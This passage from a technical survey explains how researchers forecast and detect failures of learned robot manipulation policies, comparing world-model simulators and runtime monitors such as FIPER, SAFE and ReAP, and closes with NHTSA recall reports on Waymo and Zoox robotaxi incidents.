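Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts for the hybrid policy, which were blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. After further training, the policy succeeded 2 to 7 times as often in those conditions. It also did 2 to 5 times better under other colours of light and background that weren't in the new data. The multiples are large partly because the starting rates were low, since a policy that already succeeds 65% of the time can't improve sevenfold.

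The researchers didn't train another copy on the same amount of data from conditions with good forecasts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*. They trained policies on different amounts of data for each pair of conditions, fitted a curve to the results and collected more data where the curve was rising fastest. In one version they measured success by running the policies, and in another they replaced success with the similarity between the policy's embeddings of training images and of images from the target environment, an idea they took from RoboART.

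The table shows the average success rate on three simulated tasks after collecting 20 or 100 extra demonstrations.

| How the new data were chosen | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 63% | 67% |
| Measured success | 61% | 69% |
| Equal shares for all conditions | 53% | 64% |
| Only the condition with the lowest success | 58% | 60% |

Embedding similarity worked nearly as well as measured success and needed no test runs. Its advantage over splitting the demonstrations equally shrank to 3 points with 100 demonstrations, and the equal split did better on one of the three tasks. On a real robot, similarity identified the most useful pair of conditions in two tasks but ranked the two pairs in the wrong order in a third. So it seems good enough for deciding where to collect data next, where a mistake wastes a few hours of work.

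### Is success one minus the anomaly rate?

RoboART's forecasts assume that a policy's success rate is about one minus the share of images flagged as unusual. No theorem supports this. In normal conditions, the threshold makes the number of flagged images match the number of failures, but the flagged images may not come from the failed attempts. If 35 of 100 normal attempts fail and the detector flags 35 images, the totals match even if none of those images comes from a failed attempt. For a changed condition, the assumption requires the number of flagged images to grow in step with the number of failures.

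Forecasts can be wrong if they treat every unfamiliar condition as a failure. In the tests in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, policies succeeded in 29% to 57% of out-of-distribution attempts in simulation, and in 50% and 67% on two real tasks. A detector that flagged all of those starting images as failures would forecast 0% success each time. *EqC* (2026) also notes that policies can succeed in changed scenes, and that robots in normal scenes often fail because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors accumulate.

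Distance from the training data can still help predict success. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) tested whether the visual distance between a recorded experience and a new scene predicts whether a robot using that experience will succeed there. For image-based policies, a successful pairing of experience and scene had a smaller distance than a failed one with probability 0.85 to 0.96 when the scene's appearance changed, and 0.70 to 0.91 when its layout changed.

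The link between failure and distance from the training data seems to weaken as the data cover more positions. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested a low-cost arm with a ball in ten places. After 12 training episodes, the arm did worse where the ball was further from any training position (correlation −0.53). After 200 episodes, every test position was within 11 millimetres of a training one, and the link disappeared (+0.15). Ten positions are too few to establish this firmly, but it makes sense that a policy with data everywhere would fail for other reasons.

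Majumdar and colleagues also tested the assumption without the image editor. They scored about 20 real starting images from each changed condition, which gave average gaps of 0.20 and 0.21. Real images should work better than edited ones, and the researchers attribute the poor result to having a fifth as many images. The test was also somewhat compromised because they loosened the threshold for the plain diffusion policy, since the usual one flagged most images in the changed conditions. They did this by calibrating as if the policy normally succeeded 80% of the time instead of 65%.

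In the main test, the hybrid policy's average gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the number of neighbours k and the number of stored normal images. The headline result uses the best combination, but an engineer who hasn't run the hardware trials wouldn't know which one that is.

A starting image can't show some risky conditions. A full bottle can look like an empty one, and a camera can't measure how slippery an object is before the gripper touches it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that RoboART misses such hidden changes. Faults in the robot itself can be just as hard to see. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), errors in the motors' response or the joint sensors' readings cut a nearly perfect success rate to almost zero.

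Physics simulators let engineers vary such properties directly. *ROBOGATE* (2026) searches for failures across eight properties of a pick-and-place task, including friction, the object's mass (from 50 grams to 2 kilograms) and how far its centre of mass is from the middle. But building a simulator whose images look real enough for a camera-based policy can take months.

### Running the policy inside a generated video

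A video simulator, usually called a world model, is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy chooses a movement based on the generated images, the simulator generates the images that follow, and this repeats until the task ends. A forecast made this way covers the whole attempt instead of only the first image, and it doesn't need the assumption about anomaly rates.

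A Google DeepMind team further trained its video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings to make such forecasts. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared the forecasts with more than 1,600 real attempts by eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. To simulate changed conditions, they used an image editor to alter the overhead view and another version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. (RoboART, by contrast, edits each camera's image separately, so a new object may look different in each.) The researchers then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table.

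They tested their best policy under four changes: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly forecast that the toys would reduce success the least and the unfamiliar object the most. Forecast and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but the forecast rates were too low. The correlation is based on only four conditions, whereas RoboART's rankings covered 12.

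The videos can show how the robot fails. When the researchers told the policy to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the simulated robot went for a banana instead. In another generated scene, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block, and a real robot did the same when the researchers staged the scene with props. The researchers present these unsafe cases as examples and don't report how often the simulator predicted unsafe behavior that the real robot didn't show.

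The simulated attempts lasted only 8 seconds, and people had to judge the videos. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extended the attempts to 30 seconds and used a vision-language model as the judge. Its simulator ran 4,186 attempts by eight policies in about 100 hours on one graphics processor. The policies' simulated scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots.

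The table compares these results with those of other recent studies. Only the first four rows use real robots as the reference.

| Method | What the forecasts compare | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART, hybrid policy | 12 conditions | Real robot | Rank correlation 0.8, average gap 10 points |
| RoboART, plain diffusion policy | 12 conditions | Real robot | Rank correlation 0.7, average gap 19 points |
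| Veo simulator | 4 conditions | Real robot | Correlation 0.86, forecasts too low |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies | Real robots | Correlation 0.989 |
| *PrimeSim* (2026) | 8 policies | Physics simulator | Correlation 0.99, average gap 2.8 points |
| *DreamTrue* (2026) | 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty | Physics simulator | Rank correlation 0.94, average gap 7.1 points |

These correlations can overstate a simulator's accuracy. A simulator that always forecast half the real success rate would have a correlation of 1. Some studies also give the simulator information that would not be available before deployment. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real robots across six policies, but its simulator received the policy's whole sequence of movements for each attempt. It had to predict only the result of those movements, not how the policy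 would react.

Ranking policies is a different problem from finding the conditions in which one policy fails. A simulator can correctly rank policy A above policy B overall without predicting how either will perform when the table is higher.

### Small changes that cause failure

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this second problem directly in *WorldFailBench*. In a physics simulator, they moved, turned or resized an object in small steps until they found two neighbouring conditions where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They collected 60 such pairs and remeasured the success rates with fresh random starts, so that pairs chosen by luck would not distort the result. Then they ran the same policies in seven video simulators.

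Each video simulator had to pick the worse of two conditions. The best one for each kind of change was right in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. Rerunning the physics simulator gave the right order in 95% to 100% of pairs. The video simulators underestimated the change in success in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%). For example, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four simulators forecast an improvement, one forecast no change, and two forecast a drop of only 20 points.

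The simulator that best matched the policies' overall success rates was the worst of the seven at judging changes in size, getting 29% of pairs right. The test left out the Veo simulator and RoboWorld and used a physics simulator as its reference, so those two might do better. Even so, a simulator that ranks policies well may miss risky conditions.

Part of the problem is that video generators learn what usually happens. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical scenes that should end differently, such as a ball that falls through a pipe in one scene and gets stuck in the other. For that pair, seven of the 11 showed the ball falling through both times, and only two got both outcomes right. A comparable case for a robot is a grasp that misses by a few millimetres. *ProWorld* (2026) warns that simulators can generate a successful grasp where a real one would fail, which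 raises the forecast of success and hides the failure. Training on simulated failures reduced the problem in its tests, and *DreamTrue* used a different kind of extra training to cut its average gap from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

A small number of real attempts can correct for a simulator's average error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs some scenes both in simulation and on the robot, and uses the difference to adjust the success rate from a much larger set of simulated scenes. Suppose the simulator forecasts 40% success over 1,000 scenes. In 30 scenes tried both ways, it forecasts 45% but the robot succeeds in 60%. The corrected estimate is 40 + 15 = 55%, with a margin of error that depends on how much the gap between simulator and robot varies from scene to scene.

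In experiments with a physics simulator, this reduced the number of real attempts needed for an equally precise estimate by 20% to 25%. The reduction is modest because the correction takes real attempts, and an engineer would need new ones for each condition where the simulator's error might differ.

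## Recorded task attempts by learned manipulation policies

Forecasts made before deployment give only a success rate, so a runtime monitor has to identify the individual attempts that will fail. To test a monitor, researchers record many attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks, then check how early and how reliably its score separates failures from successes.

In most of these studies, researchers run a learned policy many times, often changing objects or positions to produce enough failures, and label each rollout as a success or a failure. They use some of the successful rollouts to set the alarm threshold, usually a band that varies over time. Then they replay the other rollouts through the monitor and note when it first raises an alarm. The recordings continue past any alarm and show how each attempt ended, so the researchers can count every miss and false alarm. They can also test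 several monitors on the same rollouts. But these tests can't show whether stopping the robot at the alarm would have prevented the failure.

### Scoring accuracy and earliness together

Balanced accuracy, here the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, ignores timing, so a monitor that waits until the end and then reports whether the robot has failed gets a perfect score. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, the paper that presents FIPER, therefore introduced time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for earlier alarms. As Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) write it in *ReAP*, the formula is

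$$\mathrm{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{caught}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{success}}}\right)$$

The sum runs over the failed rollouts that the monitor caught. For each of them, tᵢ is the time of the first alarm and Tᵢ is the length of the rollout. N_quiet is the number of successful rollouts without an alarm.

Suppose a monitor catches 8 of 10 failures, each a quarter of the way through the rollout, and raises a false alarm in 2 of 10 successes. Its balanced accuracy is 0.8, and its time-weighted accuracy is ½ × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8) = 0.7.

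A monitor scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the start, never raises an alarm, or judges every rollout correctly but only at the last moment. So 0.5 is the baseline, and a score near 1 is possible only if failures are predictable from the start.

Time-weighted accuracy is based on the time from the alarm to the end of the recording, not to the failure, so it does not measure lead time. If a robot drops a mug 30% of the way through an attempt and fumbles until the time limit, an alarm at 40% receives a credit of 0.6 even though it came after the drop.

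### Monitors that learn only from successes

Recorded failures are scarce, so several monitors learn only from successful rollouts.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, which combines two such monitors. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. One monitor, STAC, samples many plans each time and measures how much the new set differs from the previous one where they overlap. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right gets a high score. The other monitor uses a vision-language model to assess, from the video so far, whether the robot is making progress on its task.

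When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model detected 9, and together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful attempts. But the researchers state that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. A lack of progress is visible only after the robot stops making progress, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer.

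FAIL-Detect (2025) uses only the policy's observations. It trains a flow-matching model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on the policy's embeddings of observations from successful rollouts. Running the model backwards turns an observation into a list of noise values. These values look like typical noise for familiar observations but tend to be unusually large for unfamiliar ones, so the score is the sum of their squares.

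#### How FIPER works

FIPER argues that neither unfamiliar observations nor uncertain actions are enough on their own to predict failure, because a policy can cope with some unfamiliar scenes and can be briefly uncertain during a successful attempt. It therefore raises an alarm only when both occur at the same time.

It measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, trained on successful rollouts. The score is the distance between the outputs of the trained network f and the random network g for the observation O, which both receive from the policy's own image encoder:

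$$s(O_t) = \lVert f(O_t) - g(O_t) \rVert$$

To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans from the policy at each decision, depending on the task. For each future moment in the plans, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and finds the share p of plans that put the gripper in each cell c. The entropy of these shares is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

FIPER sums the entropy over all the moments in the plan. It uses entropy instead of variance because a confident policy may have several good options. If half of the plans pass 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, but the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. If the policy has no clear option and its plans are spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 2 centimetres wide, the entropy rises to 3 bits, but the standard deviation falls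 to about 4.6 centimetres. A monitor based on variance would therefore raise an alarm for the confident policy instead of the uncertain one.

Both scores are sums over the most recent decisions. The researchers also tested STAC's approach of adding up scores over the whole attempt. This could raise accuracy, but the alarms came much later, and the researchers concluded that the approach recognised failures mainly because failed attempts last longer.

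#### What FIPER's tests found

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Of the 1,540 test rollouts, 1,090 were in changed conditions. The researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

The table shows averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is the share of the maximum rollout length that had passed when the monitor caught a failure.

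| Monitor | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, from Sentinel | 0.57 | 0.68 | 42% |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 0.60 | 0.69 | 35% |
| FIPER, unfamiliar observations only | 0.59 | 0.67 | 18% |
| FIPER, uncertain actions only | 0.63 | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 0.65 | 0.78 | 30% |

FIPER did best on average, but it had the highest time-weighted accuracy on only one of the five tasks, pushing the chair (0.83). On block sorting it scored 0.54, barely more than a monitor that never raises an alarm would score. The researchers chose each method's window length and type of threshold based on its results on these tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

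Each of FIPER's two scores was higher on average in failures under familiar conditions than in successes under changed conditions, which is good evidence that they measure more than novelty. The rope task also shows why a monitor has to keep running after the start. When the researchers twisted the rope around its own axis, the rope looked normal in the first image but sprang back after the robot had laid down one end.

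The researchers compared FIPER's rule with one that raises an alarm when either score is high. They tried both rules with three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band for the whole attempt | Both high | 72% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Band for the whole attempt | Either high | 98% | 82% | 0.54 |
| One constant value | Both high | 59% | 13% | 0.61 |
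| One constant value | Either high | 93% | 57% | 0.59 |
| Set separately for each moment | Both high | 91% | 35% | 0.65 |
| Set separately for each moment | Either high | 100% | 95% | 0.51 |

Requiring both scores to be high removes most of the false alarms. But FIPER's best result still includes false alarms in 35% of successful attempts, and it uses the only kind of threshold without a guarantee for a whole attempt. If a robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, this version would catch about 9 of the 10 failures and interrupt about 32 successes, so about 22% of its alarms would be correct.

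The band has a guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate, which the researchers set between 1% and 10%, but the measured rate was 16%. One likely reason is that most test rollouts took place in changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also trained the novelty network on the same rollouts they used for calibration, which they acknowledge invalidates the strict proof of the guarantee.

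*FIDeL* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to dismiss harmless anomalies. This is similar to AESOP's slow stage, so it should also depend on the quality of the model's information about the particular robot's weaknesses.

### Reading the policy's internal state

Monitors can also learn from failed rollouts if researchers have recorded some. SAFE, from 2025, trains a small classifier on the internal features that a policy computes when choosing an action. The policy computes these features anyway, so the classifier adds almost no delay and needs no separate vision model.

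A recording usually has just one label, success or failure, for the whole attempt. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that SAFE applies this label to every moment in its training data. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp a failure too. One version of SAFE gives later moments more weight, but it still assumes all failures develop at the same pace.

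Park and colleagues' own detector is trained to find the moment that reveals a failure. Training pushes the highest score in a failed attempt above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in the score within each failed attempt and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. Compared with giving every moment in an attempt the same label, this improved balanced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points with the policy OpenVLA and by 18.6 with π0, a policy that generates a sequence of actions at a time.

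### Scoring an action before the robot carries it out

A scene can look normal just before a robot makes a bad move. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 monitor, ReAP, therefore evaluates both the current image and the movement the policy is about to make.

They train it in two stages on recorded successes and failures. In the first stage, a detector learns to compress the camera images into 256 numbers and turn these into a risk score between 0 and 1. The target score is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so an image a quarter of the way through a failed rollout gets a target of 0.25. Like SAFE's weights, these targets are only a rough guess at when the trouble began, but they need no labels for individual moments.

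In the second stage, the researchers freeze the detector and train a predictor. Its inputs are the current image, in the detector's compressed form, and the next H actions the policy proposes. H is 1 for OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time, and 10 for the other policies. The predictor estimates the 256 numbers that the detector would compute after those actions. The recording shows what actually happened next, so the training error is

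$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_{t+H} \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{risk}}$$

Here ẑ is the predicted list of numbers, z is the list computed from the real future image, and d is the length of each list, 256. The last term penalises wrong risk scores for the predicted state. With OpenVLA, training on the first term alone gave a time-weighted accuracy of 0.493, the second alone gave 0.642, and both gave 0.683.

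While the robot works, the frozen detector scores both the current state and the predicted one. ReAP raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold. In one recorded failure, the gripper turned too far during a grasp. The proposed actions raised an alarm, but the current images never did.

#### ReAP's results

Liu and colleagues tested four policies in simulation. OpenVLA and π0 worked on LIBERO-10, a set of ten manipulation tasks. π0.5, a successor of π0, and Fast-WAM each worked on eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. Each cell below gives the time-weighted accuracy, with the balanced accuracy in brackets, both averaged over false-alarm settings from 5% to 25%.

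| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | 0.49 (0.58) | 0.51 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.51) |
| Diff-DAgger | – | 0.45 (0.53) | 0.51 (0.56) | 0.44 (0.46) |
| ACCEL | – | 0.63 (0.78) | 0.51 (0.64) | 0.49 (0.56) |
| Random network distillation | 0.58 (0.72) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.54 (0.59) |
| FAIL-Detect's score | 0.48 (0.53) | 0.71 (0.86) | 0.65 (0.78) | 0.55 (0.56) |
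| FIPER | 0.56 (0.81) | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.82) | 0.54 (0.60) |
| SAFE, without memory | 0.62 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.87) | 0.59 (0.67) | 0.55 (0.56) |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.50 (0.53) | 0.72 (0.87) | 0.56 (0.60) | 0.58 (0.64) |
| ReAP, current image only | 0.67 (0.74) | 0.75 (0.84) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.63 (0.75) |
| ReAP, proposed actions only | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.76 (0.83) | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.64 (0.76) |
| ReAP, either one | 0.70 (0.77) | 0.78 (0.87) | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.78) |

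Diff-DAgger and ACCEL, like STAC, measure uncertainty in how the policy generates actions. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy with all four policies, but the highest balanced accuracy only with Fast-WAM. FIPER had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP with OpenVLA and π0.5. ReAP's advantage is mostly that it warns earlier.

Most of ReAP's performance comes from recognising trouble in the current image. Adding the prediction raised time-weighted accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03 over the image detector alone. Liu and colleagues argue that the proposed actions matter a great deal, because with OpenVLA the predictor's score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when they swapped in actions from another rollout, and to 0.520 when they retrained it without actions. The second comparison exaggerates the value of the actions because the retrained predictor was a poor baseline. It still received the current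 image, and the image detector scored 0.671 using only that.

Looking further ahead didn't help either. With π0, the predictor scored 0.745 when it looked 1 step ahead, 0.755 with 10 steps and 0.736 with 30. Failed attempts on LIBERO-10 last 535 steps, so 10 steps cover less than 2% of one.

For ReAP, raising an alarm when either score was high worked better than requiring both to be high, the opposite of FIPER's result. At one setting with OpenVLA, the either-score rule caught 62 of 75 failures with 21 false alarms in 75 successes, while requiring both caught 41 with 6 false alarms. With π0, the either-score rule caught 51 of 60 failures with 3 false alarms in 90 successes, while requiring both caught 38 with 1. The difference probably comes from the training data. Each of FIPER's scores is high in many harmless situations, so requiring both prevents false alarms, but ReAP learned both of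 its scores from actual failures.

Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test rollouts for each of three tasks. ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy at stacking plates (0.818, against 0.801 for SAFE) and picking up cubes (0.718, against 0.668 for FIPER), but SAFE did better at folding cloth (0.624 against 0.603). The policy succeeded at stacking plates 75% of the time, so that test had only about 10 failures, and detecting or missing one changes the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

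#### Foresight

Foresight (2026) also predicts the result of proposed actions. According to Liu and colleagues, it starts from V-JEPA 2, a network already trained on large amounts of video, and learns how actions change that network's description of the scene. It then trains a failure detector that uses the whole history of predictions instead of one moment.

In ReAP, by contrast, the failure labels determine which details the description keeps. This may make ReAP better at recognising the kinds of failure in its training data, while Foresight's video training may help it more in new settings. The two haven't been compared directly, since Liu and colleagues didn't include Foresight in their tests. Foresight takes 184 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor, not counting the policy's own computation. ReAP's predictor adds 14 milliseconds, though on different hardware.

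### An AUROC of 0.972 and 3.32 warnings per attempt

Mahato and Ren warn against judging a monitor by a single good score. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, where it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activity in one layer of the policy as input, to recognise the steps just before a failure.

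They measured the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scores give 0.5. For example, if two positive cases score 9 and 4, and three negative cases score 5, 3 and 1, the 9 is higher than all three negative scores and the 4 is higher than two of them. The positive case therefore scores higher in 5 of the 6 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

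Within failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe. Yet the same monitor averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal images.

These results are compatible because AUROC compares pairs of steps and does not depend on how rare the positive ones are. The positive steps are those at most 15 steps before the failure, so an attempt with 500 steps has 16 positive steps and 484 negative ones. With an AUROC of 0.972, 2.8% of the negative steps, or about 14, score higher than the average positive step. A threshold low enough to catch half of the positive steps would therefore flag about 8 positive steps and 14 negative ones, so only about 36% of the flagged steps would be positive. With an AUROC of 0.689, about 150 negative steps would score higher than the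 average positive one.

AUROC also doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but a monitor needs one. Mahato and Ren set theirs at the 95th percentile. Their figures imply about 380 steps per normal attempt, so about 19 steps per attempt scored above the threshold. A warning began after two such steps in a row and lasted for three steps, and each attempt had several of these short warnings. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in 43 of its 100 normal attempts, but the researchers don't report how many were.

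The 0.972 comes only from failed attempts, so it measures how well the probe detects an approaching failure, not how well it predicts whether an attempt will fail. A score that just rose with time might also do well, because the logger records the end of the attempt as the failure time if it finds no earlier error. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be detecting task progress or poor image quality.

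They also trained and tested it on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so they describe their result as a separation found in hindsight, not a prediction about independent attempts.

### Lead time, false alarms and new tasks

Measuring lead time requires knowing when each failure began. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimate these times from the recordings of the LIBERO-10 failures, so they are approximate. For the failures each monitor caught, the table gives the average alarm time relative to the estimated start of the failure, as a share of the attempt's length. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the detection counts and balanced accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

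| Policy | Monitor | Trained on failures | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FAIL-Detect's score | No | 30% | 24% | 7.4% after onset |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | No | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after onset |
| OpenVLA | SAFE, without memory | Yes | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after onset |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | Yes | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before onset |
| π0 | STAC | No | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before onset |
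| π0 | FAIL-Detect's score | No | 84% | 12% | 9.7% after onset |
| π0 | FIPER | No | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after onset |
| π0 | SAFE, without memory | Yes | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after onset |
| π0 | ReAP | Yes | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before onset |

By this measure, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE mostly detected failures that had already begun, although their alarms often came well before the end of the recording. STAC raised early alarms on π0, but these mean little because it also raised an alarm in 78% of successful attempts.

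ReAP's result with OpenVLA has the same problem to a lesser degree, with false alarms in 27% of successful attempts. The average lead was 8.1% of an attempt, or about 43 of 535 steps. The result with π0 is better evidence of prediction, because ReAP warned before the onset of failure on average and raised false alarms in only 5% of successful attempts.

FIPER was at a disadvantage with OpenVLA, which normally proposes a single action at each step, so Liu and colleagues had to construct an artificial spread of actions for FIPER to measure. Each of these papers reports that its own method did best. On the same benchmark, SAFE's version without memory had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 with OpenVLA in Liu and colleagues' test and 0.82 on familiar tasks in Park and colleagues' test. One reason is that Liu and colleagues trained it with their own rising labels. When they gave every moment of a failed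 attempt the same label, its balanced accuracy rose to 0.80, but its average alarm came 93% of the way through the attempt, with misses counted as alarms at the very end.

Monitors that need examples of failures also take more work to set up. Liu and colleagues used 300 training rollouts for all ten LIBERO-10 tasks together, and between 40 and 200 for each task on the real robot. FIPER needs 10 to 50 successes per task and no failures. However, FIPER and STAC must sample many plans at each decision, and this sampling took about 224 milliseconds per check in Liu and colleagues' test. ReAP's image detector took 10 milliseconds.

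Park and colleagues tested whether lessons from failures carry over to other tasks by leaving some LIBERO-10 tasks out of the training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, familiar tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, familiar tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's score | 65.8 | 54.5 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| STAC | 66.5 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 49.0 |
| FIPER, uncertain actions only | 60.7 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 60.9 |
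| SAFE, without memory | 82.3 | 77.5 | 87.0 | 80.1 |
| Park and colleagues' detector | 85.2 | 83.4 | 88.5 | 89.2 |

The monitors trained on failures remained clearly ahead on new tasks. FAIL-Detect's drop is more striking because Park and colleagues had extended its score to use failed attempts. However, they allowed false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts, which is a lot for a robot that has to work unsupervised.

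Liu and colleagues found less transfer to new tasks. They trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other three. They set the thresholds using successful attempts at those three. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on all ten tasks. SAFE reached 0.65 and FIPER 0.60. ReAP's result varied by about 0.07 between training runs, so its lead over SAFE could be due to chance.

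A monitor may also have to work with a new policy, since engineers update policies often. SAFE's classifier uses one policy's internal features, so a new policy needs a new classifier. ReAP needs only images and proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's attempts and used it on π0, its time-weighted accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.780 after training on π0 itself. The drop was larger when they trained it on π0 and used it on OpenVLA, from 0.701 to 0.629.

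## Incident and recall records of vehicles in service

Vehicles on public roads fail in whatever conditions they meet, whereas researchers who test monitors on recorded attempts choose the tasks and often provoke the failures. US law requires manufacturers to document some of these road failures by filing a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. For self-driving software, a recall usually means an update or a limit on where the cars may drive. The reports describe the conditions that came before the failures, and sometimes whether the car had recognised those conditions.

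### Floods, smoke, school buses and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions where flooding was more likely on faster roads. This also predicts failure, but from weather and maps instead of the car's own sensors, so the warning can come long before a car reaches the water. However, cars will sometimes avoid roads that never flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

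In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It did not recognise the danger in time, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and first responders put out cones afterwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then updated the software on all 105 recalled vehicles.

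Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, but some drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict with a feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and some cars then treated themselves as blocking a bus when they were not. No collisions resulted, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and recalled 3,067 cars. The first known case was on 22 September, and every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November.

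The buses became a risky condition because the August release changed the car. They looked the same as before, so a detector that compares scenes with normal data would have had nothing new to flag.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this happened because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so an accurate list of closures could have warned the cars before they set out.

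Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. It improved their recognition of construction zones, changed their priorities and made them slow down when they might be in one. It also took steps to identify planned closures better. Freeway service resumed in late June, but the problem came back. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways after three cars entered closed construction zones in the city of Burlingame. In November Waymo paused freeway service and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic.

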